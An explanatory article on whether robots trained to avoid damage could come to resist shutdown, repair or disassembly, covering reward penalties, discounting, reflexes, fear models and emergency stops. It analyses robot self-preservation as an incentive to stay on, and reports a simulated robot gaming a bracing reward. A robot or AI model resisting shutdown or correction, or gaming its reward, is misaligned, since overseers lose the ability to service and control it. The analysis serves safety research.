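# Does a robot trained to avoid damage also resist shutdown, repair and disassembly?

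## Damage avoidance in robots and the question it raises

In robotics, damage avoidance is the set of methods engineers use to make a machine protect its body from falls, impacts, pressure and heat. Engineers can program the protective behaviour as a reflex or let the robot learn it. In the second case, a simulated copy practises a task by trial and error and loses points whenever something happens that could break the real machine. *Training and Simulation of Quadrupedal Robot in Adaptive Stair Climbing and Descending* (2026) describes a four-legged robot for indoor firefighting. Its designers subtract 8 points when the body, head, hip or thigh hits the ground or an obstacle, but only 0.2 for the calf, where they accept mild contact. In *SafeFall*, Meng, Liu and colleagues (2025) taught a full-sized humanoid to protect itself when it falls, which cut the peak contact force by 68.3 per cent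 compared with unprotected falls.

Related work gives robots artificial nociception. *Design and Human Evaluation of Tactile Withdrawal Reflexes for a Skin-Covered Robot* (Babayeva, Rustler and Hoffmann, 2026) defines this as detecting and encoding potentially damaging stimulation, and does not claim that the machine feels pain. In *Nociception as a Control Primitive* (Maass, 2026), a simulated care robot stays in certified service for 323 months with a nociceptive signal and for 51 months without it.

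All of this protects expensive hardware. The open question is whether a robot trained to avoid damage also comes to resist things its designers never marked as harm, such as being switched off, repaired or taken apart.

### A robot and a technician

Dowdy and Chagas Vaz (2026), in *Isaac Sim-to-Real*, trained a controller for the Unitree Go1, a small four-legged robot, in simulation and then ran it on the real machine. Their scoring table gives up to 5 points for matching the commanded speed and up to 5 for matching the commanded turn. It subtracts 10 when a thigh touches something and 1 when a calf does, mainly to steady the gait. It also subtracts points in proportion to the square of the force on each foot, so a landing at 500 newtons loses 25 times as many points as one at 100. This penalty is meant to soften contact and lower the risk of hardware damage. Falling has no separate penalty,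 but a robot that falls loses points for tilting its trunk and may well land on a thigh, which carries a larger penalty.

Suppose a technician approaches this robot while it is standing, intending to switch it off and open one of its legs. The controller's input is 48 numbers that give the speed and rotation of the trunk, the direction of gravity, the user's command, the position and speed of each joint, and the controller's own last output. It receives no camera image or power switch reading, so it can detect the technician's actions only as movement of the body, such as the trunk tipping or a knee turning without a command. In training, readings like these often meant that a fall had begun, and getting the feet back underneath the body scored well. The robot may do the same now, pushing against the technician's hands, or it may not. The controller computes nothing once the power is off,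 so any resistance has to happen earlier, while someone is reaching for the robot, holding it or tipping it over.

A *service event* is powering a robot off, handling it for maintenance, modifying it (with a new foot or new software, for example), or taking it apart. *Resistance* is behaviour that delays, hinders or prevents a service event, compared with a matched robot that had no damage training. The comparison is needed because robots push back for other reasons too. Dowdy and Chagas Vaz gave their simulated robots a random shove every 10 to 15 seconds, and the real Go1 stumbled but stayed upright through three kicks of increasing force. A robot with that training will probably brace against a technician's arm with or without penalties for damage, so only the extra bracing caused by the penalties is relevant to the question.

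### How a robot learns from penalties

The Go1's controller is a *policy*, a learned rule that turns what the robot senses into what it does. This policy is a neural network that takes in the 48 numbers and outputs 12 target positions, one for each motorized joint, 50 times a second. The *reward* is the total of the points gained and lost in a single step. A *damage penalty* subtracts points from the reward during training when a specified physical hazard occurs.

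Adding up rewards over time requires a decision about how much the future should count. The usual answer is *discounting*. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step later and so on, the training algorithm tries to make this total as large as possible:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number just below 1. For the Go1 it is 0.99 and each step lasts 0.02 seconds, so a reward one second away counts for about 60 per cent of its full value and a reward ten seconds away for less than 1 per cent. A shutdown hours away therefore had no practical effect on the training of this policy. A γ closer to 1 or longer steps would give distant rewards more weight, and this choice matters a good deal for whether a robot could have any reason to avoid being switched off.

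A *value estimate* is a network's prediction of the total discounted future reward from a given situation. In the Go1's training, a second network, the same size as the policy, supplies it. The algorithm runs 4,096 simulated robots at once, checks which actions turned out better than the value estimate had predicted, and adjusts the policy to make those actions more likely. After 5,000 rounds, which took about three hours, the policy could walk. The value estimate also extends avoidance to events that precede a penalty. Penalties for contact tend to follow stumbles, so with training the estimate falls when the robot stumbles, before anything has hit the ground, and the policy learns to avoid stumbling as well as landing hard.

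The real robot can run its policy without the scoring system that trained it. Penalties during training shaped the rule the robot now follows, and this is the accurate way to describe what people mean when they say it "wants" to avoid a penalty.

Training divides a robot's experience into *episodes*, each with a start and an end. SafeFall, for example, trains a humanoid's protective policy only on the interval from when a fall becomes unavoidable to the end of the impact, and a separate network triggers the switch to that policy. Designers can also penalize the ending itself. In *MPC-Injection* (2026), a four-legged robot loses 10 points whenever an episode terminates.

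The *training distribution* is the range of situations in training and how often each occurs. For the Go1, it includes ramps, boxes of random height, bumpy floors, varying friction and the shoves, but no technicians. *Generalization* is how the policy behaves in situations outside its training. Most of it is welcome, because without it a policy trained entirely in simulation could never have walked on real gravel and sand. Here, *overgeneralization* means that avoidance learned from specified hazards extends to events the designers did not mean the robot to avoid. The broader AI safety term *goal misgeneralization* means competently pursuing, in a new situation, a goal that fitted the training data but was not the intended one.

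### Čapek's pain nerves and Hutter's battery

The play that introduced the word "robot", *R.U.R. (Rossum's Universal Robots)* (Čapek, 1923), written in Czech in 1920, already raises the idea that self-protection might lead to more than avoiding damage. In the first act, the manager of a robot factory orders his typist, the robot Sulla, into the dissecting room to prove to a visitor that she is a machine. The visitor asks whether Sulla would let herself be cut to pieces, and Sulla says yes. Another robot, Marius, says that he does not fear death. A little later Dr. Gall, who runs the experimental department, says that he is making pain nerves for industrial reasons. Robots put their hands into machines and break their fingers because it does not hurt, and pain would be "an automatic protection against damage".

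In the second act, set ten years later, a robot named Radius is due to be sent to the stamping mill, where the factory destroys defective robots. Gall pricks Radius's hand with a needle, and Radius jerks violently. Gall then tells him that the mill will kill him and that it is terribly painful. Radius trembles, then relaxes when Gall takes the threat back.

Babayeva and colleagues suggest reading the added pain and "irritability" as a step by which the robots began to care about their bodies and eventually about themselves. The play only partly supports this reading. Radius asks more than once to be sent to the mill, minutes before he trembles. In the third act, Gall blames the robots' revolt on a secret change he made to them, chiefly to their irritability, and does not mention the pain nerves. Kinyon (1999), in *The Phenomenology of Robots*, counts the pain nerves as one cause among several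 and gives more weight to the robots' encounters with death. Kinyon also points out that the 1923 translation cut a character, Damon, and gave some of his lines to Radius. Its epilogue, where Radius demands experiments on live robots and then hesitates to be the subject, is therefore a poor guide to how Čapek intended Radius.

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) imagines a humanoid robot like Honda's ASIMO controlled by AIXI. AIXI is an idealized mathematical agent that considers every computable hypothesis about its surroundings and picks the action with the highest expected total reward. No computer can run it exactly. Part of the robot's reward would come from a teacher, and part from its own "well-being", for example in proportion to its battery level and the condition of its body parts. Hutter lists several questions to consider before letting such a robot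 loose, including whether it can learn self-preservation or whether some of it must be innate.

Hutter leaves that question open, but remarks nearby that without a teacher at the start, the robot would run out of battery. Present-day robots include examples of both innate and learned behavior. The withdrawal reflex that Babayeva and colleagues programmed into a robot arm is innate in Hutter's sense, and the Go1's soft footfall is learned.

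Hutter also asks whether the robot would end its own existence. He answers that it likely would if its upbringing has led it to expect maximal reward forever afterwards, and likely would not if it expects the minimum. A pure reward maximizer's attitude to being switched off therefore depends on what reward it has learned to expect afterwards.

### Incentive and similarity

According to the *explanation by incentive*, the robot resists because staying on, or staying unhandled, brings more expected reward. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) restates the standard argument that a system can't achieve most goals once it has shut down, so staying on is useful for a wide range of goals, even if nobody asked for self-preservation. The same paper describes another route, in which a system mistakes steps towards a goal for the goal itself. If the goal is to shut down, such a system may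 stay on to keep collecting credit for steps towards shutting down. Robot designers sometimes reward survival directly. *Towards Torque-Driven Reinforcement Learning for Quadruped Locomotion* (Dowdy and Chagas Vaz, 2026) includes an "alive" term with a weight of 0.75 for a simulated Unitree B1, a heavier four-legged robot, and defines being alive as keeping the base, hips and thighs clear of contact. If the robot receives 0.75 per step, an endless run is worth 75 points at a discount factor of 0.99, and the robot loses whatever remains if the run is stopped. A damage penalty alone favours shutting down, since a robot that is off receives no penalties. The incentive to resist must therefore come from what the robot gains by staying on. It can affect the robot's behaviour only if training included endings that the robot could postpone, or if the robot plans ahead when deployed.

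Under the *explanation by similarity*, the robot resists because the event shares features with the damage it was trained to avoid, such as a sudden tilt, an unexpected load on a joint or pressure on the skin. It may resist even if staying on brings it no reward. A damage signal may not distinguish harmful events from harmless ones. For example, the robot arm of Babayeva and colleagues is covered with ten pressure pads and pulls away when the pressure on a pad rises by more than 6 hectopascals. The pads measure pressure regardless of its cause, so a mechanic's firm grip can set off the same reflex as a collision. Engineers wrote that reflex by hand, so it isn't evidence of overgeneralization, but a learned policy that received the same pad readings would start with the same ambiguity. How far its avoidance spread to other events would depend on which differences the network had learned to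 detect in training. A slow, steady lift differs from a fall in several of the Go1's readings, so a policy might well treat the two differently.

Both explanations can be true of the same robot, but they predict different things. If the technician switches the robot off by radio, after a warning signal that its sensors can detect, the incentive explanation predicts resistance, provided the policy has learned what the signal means. Similarity to damage gives no reason to expect resistance here, because nothing touches the robot's body. If the technician instead picks the robot up and puts it down again, with the power on throughout and no reward at stake, any resistance points to similarity.

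The remedies differ as well. If the robot resists because of its incentives, the designer has to change the reward so that shutdown doesn't lower the expected total. If it resists because handling resembles the damaging events it was trained to avoid, the designer can add harmless handling to the training distribution, or give the policy a sensor reading that distinguishes a technician from a fall. Either remedy could fail if applied to the wrong case. A robot that loses no expected reward from shutdown might still kick when someone tips it over, and one that has learned to lie still when a technician handles it might still walk away from the off switch.

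There is no known experiment in which researchers trained a robot to avoid damage and then measured its resistance to shutdown, repair or disassembly. *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) describes shutdown tests by Anthropic, Palisade Research and Apollo Research, but these all concern AI agents, and the paper lists autonomous robotics among the fields that still need such work.

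## How damage is turned into a signal

Robot sensors measure things like pressure, temperature, tilt or joint angle, not damage itself, so a designer has to decide which readings, or which events in a simulator, count as harm and what follows from them. These decisions affect what a robot could later confuse with damage. Most designs take one of four forms.

| Form | What the damage signal does | When it acts | Response |
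|---|---|---|---|
| Reflex | Triggers a movement when a reading crosses a threshold | While the robot works | Usually fixed |
| Penalty | Takes points away when a specified hazard occurs | In training | Learned |
| Drive | Adds points as the body nears a preferred condition, and takes them away as it moves off | In training | Learned |
| Constraint | Rules out plans whose felt wear exceeds a ceiling | While the robot works | Calculated from current or remembered readings |

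### Reflexes

In the simplest designs, one reading triggers one movement. *High-Reliability Thermoreceptors with Minimal Temporal and Spatial Variations Through Photo-Induced Patterning Thermoelectrics* describes a robot arm with a heat sensor that generates a voltage when one end gets hotter than the other. A motor runs a preset movement only when the voltage exceeds a threshold.

In *An Artificial Robot Nervous System To Teach Robots How To Feel Pain*, Kuehn and Haddadin (2016) added graded responses. They wanted to protect the robot itself, which had received much less attention than protecting people from robots. Ackerman reports in *Researchers Teaching Robots to Feel and React to Pain* that Kuehn also thought protecting robots would help protect people, because undetected damage in a robot can cause accidents.

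Their controller simulates a layer of tissue 2 centimetres thick, full of artificial nerve cells. The cells fire more when an object presses in deeper or faster, causes more stress, or makes contact repeatedly. Fixed thresholds sort each contact into one of four classes. In the "no pain" class, the arm holds its position and corrects for the disturbance. "Light pain" makes it withdraw smoothly and return once the contact ends, and "moderate pain" makes it withdraw faster and further. In "severe pain", the arm stops its task and goes passive. Its motors then only support its weight and damp its movement, and it can't resume work until a person intervenes.

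Kuehn and Haddadin tried this on a real KUKA arm, replacing the simulated tissue with a fingertip sensor, which a person pressed with a finger. They also added a heat reflex that moves every joint by 5 degrees and then waits four seconds, values they found by trial. The reflex moved the arm away from a plastic cup of freshly boiled water.

Repeated light contact makes this arm's joints stiffer, up to a limit, so a technician who keeps touching it will find it harder to push. Contact hard enough to count as severe makes the arm go limp and give way to whoever is holding it. The designer chooses what each level of the damage signal triggers, so a stronger signal doesn't have to produce stronger resistance.

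The robot arm of Babayeva and colleagues, which pulls away when the pressure on one of its pads rises by more than 6 hectopascals (hPa), replaces the separate classes with a continuous scale. From the rise in pressure, p, the controller calculates a *pain gain*, G(p), between 0 (no withdrawal) and 1 (full withdrawal):

- below 6 hPa, G = 0
- from 6 to 12 hPa, G = 0.35 × S((p − 6)/6)
- from 12 to 20 hPa, G = 0.35 + 0.65 × S((p − 12)/8)
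- from 20 hPa upwards, G = 1

S is an S-shaped curve that climbs from 0 to 1 and passes through 0.5 at the halfway point. A touch of 9 hPa is halfway between 6 and 12, so G is 0.35 × 0.5, or 0.175. At 16 hPa, G is 0.675. The 0.35 comes from experiments on people, whose joints moved about a third as far after a moderate painful stimulus as after a strong one. The pressure thresholds come from preliminary trials with this arm and skin, and don't mark the pressure at which anything breaks.

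The team compared three ways of turning the gain into movement. The simplest moves the same four joints by the same amounts no matter where or how hard someone touches the arm. The second imitates human withdrawal and scales each joint's movement according to the gain and the place of contact. On the forearm, a touch of 9 hPa bends the elbow by about 20 degrees and a touch of 16 hPa bends it by about 99 degrees, unless the joint reaches its limit first. The third moves the touched pad directly away from the contact for half a second.

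Fifteen volunteers set off these reflexes by pressing the pads with one finger, at least ten times for each version. An ordinary fingertip could produce the required pressure without endangering the arm. The same force could produce different gains, because the pressure in a pad also depends on the contact area, the place of contact and the speed of the arm. With the human-like version, part of the arm sometimes moved towards the volunteer while another part withdrew. In normal industrial use, the same skin stops the robot when it detects a collision. A mechanic's grip would therefore stop an arm with the standard setting, but an arm with the experimental reflexes may pull away.

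City University of Hong Kong's *Prof. YU Xinge's Research Team Develops Neuromorphic Robotic e-skin* (2025) describes an electronic skin, reported by Gao Yuyu, Yu Xinge and their team in December 2025, that handles the pain reflex outside the robot's central processor. Pressure sensors in a stretchable sheet produce electrical pulses. According to TechSpot, the frequency of the pulses mainly encodes how hard the skin is pressed, while their shape, size and duration identify the sensor. Signals from ordinary touch go to the central processor. When the pressure crosses the pain threshold, a signal goes straight to the motors, which made a robot arm recoil in tests. *Biomimetic Tactile Systems of Electronic Skin*, a doctoral thesis on the project, gives the skin's resolution as 10 millinewtons, roughly the weight of a gram. The team based the pain threshold on pressures that people usually find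 painful, so it too is borrowed and may be well below what would harm the robot.

Each sensor in the skin also sends a regular pulse to confirm that it works, every 75 to 150 seconds according to The Debrief's *Robots with Feelings*. If the pulses stop, the system raises an alert that the area is damaged or disconnected, but it does not trigger the reflex. A person can then replace the magnetic tile. The alert is the same whether the skin has been cut or someone has removed a tile for servicing. The system can also have trouble interpreting several contacts at once, which usually occur when a person lifts or holds a robot.

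### Penalties for falling

The two most developed penalty systems both protect the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 motorized joints. In SafeFall, Meng and colleagues use two networks. The *fall predictor* classifies the robot as safe or falling from the tilt and rotation of its pelvis and the position and speed of every joint. To train it, they simulated 81,920 runs of a walking controller disturbed by pushes, slips, trips, delays, noisy sensors and wrong physical settings. They labelled the first two-thirds of each run as safe and the last moments before impact as falling, and left out the ambiguous part in between. The version that treated the final 0.2 seconds as falling raised a false alarm in 0.06 per cent of stable states and gave 0.41 seconds of warning.

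When the predictor detects a fall, a second network, the protective policy, takes over. Its damage penalty in training has three parts:

damage penalty = w₁ × contact + w₂ × joint load + w₃ × torque

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ set how much each term counts. The contact term takes the force on each body part beyond that part's own weight and multiplies it by a sensitivity. The sensitivity is 1,000 for fragile or expensive parts such as the head and hands, 1 for the shins and shoulders, and 0.5 for the torso, thighs and elbows, so a blow to the head counts 2,000 times as much as an equal blow to the torso. The term combines 0.3 times the highest of these values with their average over all the body parts in contact. The joint load term compares the force passing through each joint with the joint's mechanical capacity, and the torque term counts external torque beyond the motor's rated maximum.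 These limits come from the robot's specifications, so they are closer to the point of actual damage than the thresholds of the pain reflexes are.

However, the policy never receives these forces as input. The simulator calculates them for scoring, but the real robot can't measure them. The policy's only inputs are tilt, rotation, joint movement and its own recent commands, so it learned to respond to patterns of movement that came before large forces in training. If a service event produces a similar pattern, the policy has no force reading to tell them apart.

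The 68.3 per cent cut in peak contact force comes from a test on more than 5,000 simulated falls. The share of falls with a blow to a protected region, such as the head or hands, also dropped from 99 per cent to 0.7 per cent. Both figures compare SafeFall with a robot whose walking controller keeps running as it falls. On the real G1, Meng and colleagues compared it with a robot whose motors only damp the movement. The peak impulse, which measures force accumulated over a tenth of a second, was 286.1 newton-seconds with SafeFall and 367.1 with damping alone, a cut of 22.1 per cent. This cut is smaller than the one in simulation, but the baseline was stronger and the measure was different. The closest simulated comparison, which also used the damping baseline, shows a cut of 18 per cent.

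Meng and colleagues also tested their system with a walking controller that had a very different gait. The protective policy still halved the peak contact force without further training, but they had to retrain the fall predictor because what it had learned about falls was partly specific to the original gait. The predictor raised no false alarms when the researchers gently pushed the real robot, but they did not test it while someone was lifting or holding the robot. The protective policy stays inactive until the predictor predicts a fall, so it can interfere with servicing only if the predictor misclassifies the servicing as a fall.

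Shi, Lyu and Wang (2025), in *Discovering Self-Protective Falling Policy for Humanoid Robot via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained a G1 humanoid with nine reward terms, all of them penalties. These covered contact force anywhere on the body, with larger penalties for the head, torso and pelvis, as well as joints hitting their limits, high torque and jerky movement. As training went on, the pushes became stronger and the starting postures more varied. Some falls began when a hip motor failed, so during training the loss of power in a joint was a sign that damage might follow.

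The resulting policy braces the body with its arms in a triangle and spreads its legs to lower its centre of mass. In simulation it produced lower contact forces than three alternatives (the ordinary walking policy, motors with no torque, and holding a fixed pose), although the fixed pose was gentler on the joint limits. In an earlier attempt, Shi and colleagues gave points directly for bracing with the arms. The simulated robot learned to score them in a way they had not intended, by pushing its arms out straight against the ground, which would probably have broken a real robot's joints. They noticed the problem because they could watch the falls. They could not have noticed an unwanted response to maintenance this way, because the simulation did not include maintenance.

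In the hardware trial, a researcher pushed the robot while it was walking on the spot, and the team switched on the falling policy at the same moment. A robot set up this way can't use its falling policy against a technician unless someone turns it on. In SafeFall, a network triggers the switch instead. When a single policy handles both walking and self-protection, like the one on the Go1, damage avoidance is always active.

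### Learned danger and bodily drives

In both falling systems, the designers fixed the penalty formula in advance, and a simulator supplied the forces. In *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear*, Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues (2016) instead used a network to compute part of the penalty. An agent that has learned to avoid a catastrophe stops encountering it, and as the agent's policy changes, its network can forget what it learned and the agent can end up in the same catastrophe again. To counter this, they added a *fear model*, a second network that estimates the probability that a catastrophe is imminent. The training algorithm penalizes the agent in proportion to this estimate.

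If the fear model puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.3 and the designers have given fear a weight of 10, the agent loses 3 points for being in that situation, even if nothing goes wrong. Agents trained this way improved on several Atari games and solved small test problems that ordinary training had failed to solve. Lipton and colleagues also proved a limit on how much the penalty can reduce average reward, and showed that the method still works when the fear model makes some classification errors. The limit applies only to the average, so the fear model could still give a high score to a particular harmless situation.

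With a fear model, avoidance can spread too far in two ways. The policy can overgeneralize its response to the hazard, which can also happen when a formula defines the hazard, as in SafeFall. The fear model can also be wrong about the hazard. For example, it might give a high score to a robot lying on its side on a workbench because robots on their sides had usually just fallen. The agent would then lose points for lying there and learn to avoid the workbench, and the error would be in the penalty rather than in the agent's response to it. This can only happen if the workbench, or something that looks like it to the sensors, appears while the policy is still learning.

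Sanchez (2025), in *Avoiding Death through Fear Intrinsic Conditioning*, applies a similar idea to *terminal states*, the states in which an episode ends. In a simulated street scene, the agent can "die" but receives no penalty that would teach it to be careful. A network with an added memory produces a fear signal, and the agent comes to avoid the places where episodes end. Sanchez varied the threshold at which the signal activates and obtained a range of behaviours that he compares to anxiety disorders. The fear is tied to the end of the episode, and the scoring includes no physical hazard to the agent's body. In ordinary training, how much reward a robot loses when an episode ends depends on how the algorithm treats the reward that would have come afterwards.

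A drive uses the condition of the whole body, where a penalty needs a list of hazards. In *homeostatic reinforcement learning*, a method modelled on the way animals regulate temperature or hunger, the designer chooses a set point for each internal quantity. The drive D is the distance between the body's present state and those set points. As *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (2025) explains, the reward is proportional to the change in D from one step to the next:

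r = β(Dₜ − Dₜ₊₁)

At each step, the robot's reward is β times the decrease in D, its deviation from the set points, where β is a positive constant. Suppose a motor has a set point of 40 degrees and has reached 70, so D is 30. If the robot rests and the motor cools to 60, D falls to 20 and the robot earns 10β. If the motor then heats back up to 70, the robot loses 10β. If the motor stays at 70, the reward is zero at every step, however bad 70 may be for the motor. Without discounting, the intermediate values of D cancel in the sum, so the total reward is β times D at the start minus D at the end. *Linking Homeostasis to Reinforcement Learning* (2025) states that, in general, maximizing this reward is mathematically equivalent to minimizing the deviation from the set points.

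A drive could therefore make repair attractive, which a damage penalty alone does not. If a technician replaces a worn joint and the robot's sensors register the improvement, D falls and the robot gains reward. Hutter imagined a similar robot, a humanoid whose reward depends on its battery level and the condition of its parts. However, it would be rewarded for being in good condition at each moment, while the homeostatic robot is rewarded for moving towards good condition. When there are several set points, one large need reduces the reward for meeting another under some definitions of D, so a robot with an almost flat battery might gain little reward from having a hot motor cooled.

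The set points determine what the robot protects. *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* argues that they should reflect what the agent needs to keep functioning, and adds that a body in poor condition makes it harder for the agent to look after itself. If "power on" were a set point, switching the robot off would count as a move away from it. If motor temperature were the only set point, a shutdown that let the motors cool would count as an improvement, at least if the training recorded what happened after the shutdown.

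### A cost the robot remembers

Maass takes nociception out of the reward and puts it into the robot's planning. The reason is that a machine can't find out how fast its own body wears without wearing it out. A policy trained on many simulated bodies knows what is typical, but the particular body it ends up in may be weaker. Maass therefore keeps the policy's parameters fixed during the machine's working life and lets it record how much wear it felt during each kind of work. In each period the planner chooses how to divide its time:

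maximize Σ aⱼyⱼ, subject to Σ aⱼcⱼ ≤ τ

Here aⱼ is the share of time spent on activity j, yⱼ is the activity's estimated output, cⱼ is the wear the machine is expected to feel from it, and τ is the ceiling. Suppose heavy work yields 10 units a day with a felt wear of 0.6, light work yields 7 with a felt wear of 0.2, and the ceiling is 0.38. The planner can then assign at most 45 per cent of the time to heavy work and the rest to light work, which yields 8.35 units a day. With a penalty instead of a ceiling, a high enough price for heavy work would outweigh any amount of wear. Maass prefers the ceiling because its value can be derived from the mechanics of the material, while someone would have to choose the size of a penalty.

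The method depends on memory because the wear signal exists only during the harmful work. The machine treats an activity it has not tried, or whose readings it has lost, as causing no wear. If the planner in the example loses its record of the wear from heavy work, it goes back to doing only heavy work. Maass proves that the ceiling never affects a machine that retains no readings.

All the numerical results come from simulation. The main test models the knees of 2,000 floor layers, using wear rates from published medical data. Knees worked at full effort last until age 55.2 on average. Sensing the wear but keeping only the latest reading extends this to 56.2, while full memory extends it to 59.6 and raises career output from 33.7 to 36.1 units. About 69 per cent of the bodies gain working years and none lose any. Knees without lasting memory are put back to heavy work 6.6 times in a career,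 which never happens to those with it. In a fleet of machines, each with a hidden weakness for one type of work, 15 per cent are written off when they have both the signal and the memory, compared with 53 per cent without the memory and 55 per cent without the signal.

For the care robot, by contrast, adding lasting memory cuts certified service from 323 months to 289. Memory helps a machine that has to do an activity to learn how much wear it causes. This robot can use its motor signals to work out the wear from every activity at once, so it doesn't need to remember earlier wear.

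Avoidance can also outlast its cause if the planner never forgets. After a technician replaces a worn joint, the planner may still assign the old cost to the work that wore it out, and may do less of that work than the new joint could bear. This would not be resistance to the repair, because Maass's planner chooses only among kinds of work and has no action that could delay or prevent servicing.

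### Fixed triggers and learned ones

An engineer can list in advance everything that triggers a fixed reflex. Babayeva's arm has only one trigger, pressure on a pad. Years of maintenance will not add another, so the arm will never start pulling away at the sight of a toolbox, though it may still pull away when a mechanic grips it.

Nobody can list every sensor pattern that will trigger avoidance in a learned policy, because training can attach avoidance to any pattern that tended to come before a penalty, including patterns the designers never considered. If servicing the robot produces such a pattern, for example when someone lifts it, the robot could show avoidance the first time this happens, even if the policy stopped learning before deployment.

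Some reflexes can also change with experience. *Self healable neuromorphic memtransistor elements for decentralized sensory signal processing in robotics* describes a robot arm whose skin contains electronic components that associate touch with pain, so that the combination can trigger an escape movement. If a technician's light touch repeatedly came shortly before a painful one, the light touch alone might come to trigger the escape. Engineers would then have to retest the arm after every few repairs, because its triggers could have changed since it left the factory.

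## What shutdown, repair and disassembly share with damage

Whether shutdown, repair or disassembly could trigger learned avoidance depends partly on how much it has in common with real damage. Engineers use "damage" in at least three senses, and a robot can be damaged in one sense but not the others.

### Three meanings of damage

In a robot with artificial nociception, "damage" often means a sensor reading over a threshold, such as the 6 hPa at which Babayeva and colleagues' robot arm starts to withdraw. The electronic skin in *A Bioinspired Perceptual Sensor for Spatiotemporal Decoding of Haptic and Pain Stimuli*, intended for artificial limbs, signals pain at 12.80 kPa because the current in one of its components starts to behave differently at that load, not because anything breaks. Thresholds can also change as a robot moves. In *Adaptive Electronic Skin Sensitivity for Safe Human-Robot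 Interaction*, Rustler, Misar and Hoffmann (2024) adjusted the thresholds of a moving arm's skin pads 25 times a second, so a press that counts as a collision at one moment might not count at the next.

*Physical harm* is a change in the part itself, such as a crack, a cut or a bent shaft. NPTEL's engineering course notes, *Structural Health Monitoring*, quote a 2006 definition by Farrar of damage as changes to a system's material, geometry or connections that make the system perform worse. Without the condition about performance, most repairs would count as damage, since fitting a new part also changes the material and the connections.

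*Lasting loss of function* means that the robot can no longer do its job. Electropedia, the International Electrotechnical Commission's online vocabulary, defines *failure* (2017) as the loss of the ability to perform as required. Its entry for *fault* (2015) attributes the resulting inability to the item's internal state. An OPC Foundation industrial standard quotes a related definition that excludes any inability during preventive maintenance or other planned actions, or from a lack of external resources. By that definition, a robot has no fault if it can't walk because a technician has its leg open or because nobody has supplied it with power.

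Pressing Babayeva's robot arm firmly with a fingertip exceeds its threshold but doesn't harm it. A scratch on a robot's thigh cover is physical harm in the everyday sense, but it may not trigger a sensor or affect how the robot walks. A robot can also lose function while its body stays intact. Fourier's *After Operation Completion*, a page from a humanoid robot's manual, warns that forcing a shutdown by holding the power switch for 15 seconds may corrupt files.

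In *Bio-Inspired Internal Representations of Tactile Sensation, Pain, and Damage for Artificial Skin*, Fukagawa and Matsumoto (2026) tested how well a machine can distinguish hard contact from harm. Their skin is a grid of copper wires under a millimetre of silicone, with readings taken at 36 crossing points. They trained a network on 300 short recordings of a hand touching intact skin to learn what normal touch looks like. A brief departure from normal raises the network's pain score, and a persistent one raises its damage score. The network can report new damage only while it is also reporting pain.

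They then cut the skin with a utility knife and touched it lightly every two seconds. A simple threshold on the raw signal reported damage in 116 of 337 frames from the cut skin and 109 of 346 from intact skin, so it barely distinguished cut skin from intact skin. The network reported damage in 117 frames from the cut skin and none from the intact skin, but it still missed about two thirds of the frames from the cut skin. Its damage score also fell again after the pain signal stopped, although the cut was still there.

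When Fukagawa and Matsumoto pressed intact skin hard once a second, the network wrongly reported damage in 72 of 340 frames, or 21 per cent. In their abstract they claim zero false positives under strong contact, but they got that result in the test with light touches. A technician's work often involves the kind of firm, repeated contact that produced the false reports.

### Five features compared

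The table compares typical service events with a damaging fall. Powering off and disassembly have two rows each because the answer depends on the details. Modification has three rows.

| Event | Force or contact | Loss of sensor signal | Loss of movement or balance | Loss of future function | End of activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Damaging fall, for comparison | Strong | Possible | Yes | Often | Often |
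| Motor power cut while standing | Strong, on landing | Possible | Yes | If the fall breaks something | Yes |
| Power-off after sitting down | Slight | Yes, once the computer is off | Movement only | No | Until restart |
| Handling for maintenance | Yes | Rarely | Often | No | Usually a pause |
| Replacing a skin tile | Slight | From that tile | No | No | No |
| Replacing a worn joint | Yes | From that joint | Until the new joint works | No, function improves | A pause |
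| Silent software change | No | No | No | Only if the new software is worse | No |
| Disassembly for reuse | Yes | Yes | Yes | No, once reassembled | Until reassembly |
| Disassembly for scrap | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | For good |

Force, missing signals and lost balance can all appear in a robot's sensor readings, so the trained network could respond to a service event that causes them as if it were damage. Future function and the end of activity are not sensor readings and can influence a policy only through the reward that training taught it to pursue, so they are relevant to the explanation by incentive. The explanation by similarity therefore applies well to replacing a joint but barely to a silent software change.

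### When switching off causes a fall

Cutting the power usually makes a stationary robot arm safe, according to Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*. An arm can still sag when it loses power, and Brooks Automation's *E-Stop Stopping Time and Distance* describes a "soft" stop that leaves the motors powered to prevent this. A walking humanoid falls over if its power is cut, and according to Machine Design the fall may be more dangerous than the hazard that prompted the stop. Tech Briefs (2025) quotes Melonee Wise, then chief product officer of the humanoid maker Agility Robotics, as saying that the industry did not yet have even a basic red stop button.

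The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) committee draft ISO/CD 25785-1, *Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*, covers robots with "actively controlled stability", meaning those that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. These robots may have legs or wheels. The draft applies only to workplaces that keep the public out or restrict access. It excludes household robots and any robot whose speed and direction are entirely controlled by an operator. The committee is still reviewing the draft, so the requirements may change.

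Rainbow Robotics' *Emergency Stop Procedures*, from the manual for the company's legged robot RBQ, shows that the physical effects of an emergency stop depend on how someone triggers it. A button on the robot's back puts every joint into a heavily damped state. The joints then oppose outside forces but don't respond to commands, and the robot may sink to the floor. This stiffness comes from a motor setting and would be the same in a robot without damage training, so it doesn't count as resistance here. The emergency button in the control app instead cuts power to all the motors. The legs don't lock, so the robot can slide, roll or fall on a slope, stairs or a slippery floor.

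According to the manual, RBQ may also stop or cut its own motor power after certain events, including a detected fall. Power loss can therefore come before or after a fall. A policy trained on data from such a robot could learn to associate the two, even though many shutdowns involve no fall.

Boston Dynamics' *Robot Services* describes two ways that Spot, a four-legged robot, can lose motor power. One cuts the power abruptly, and the robot drops. The other, which the manufacturer encourages, is a command that gently sits the robot down and then turns off the motors. The abrupt cut can also happen without a person's involvement, when a program that must check in at regular intervals fails to do so. ManualsHive's *Boston Acoustics SPOT User Manual*, a mislabelled copy of the robot's user guide, warns that falls can damage the robot.

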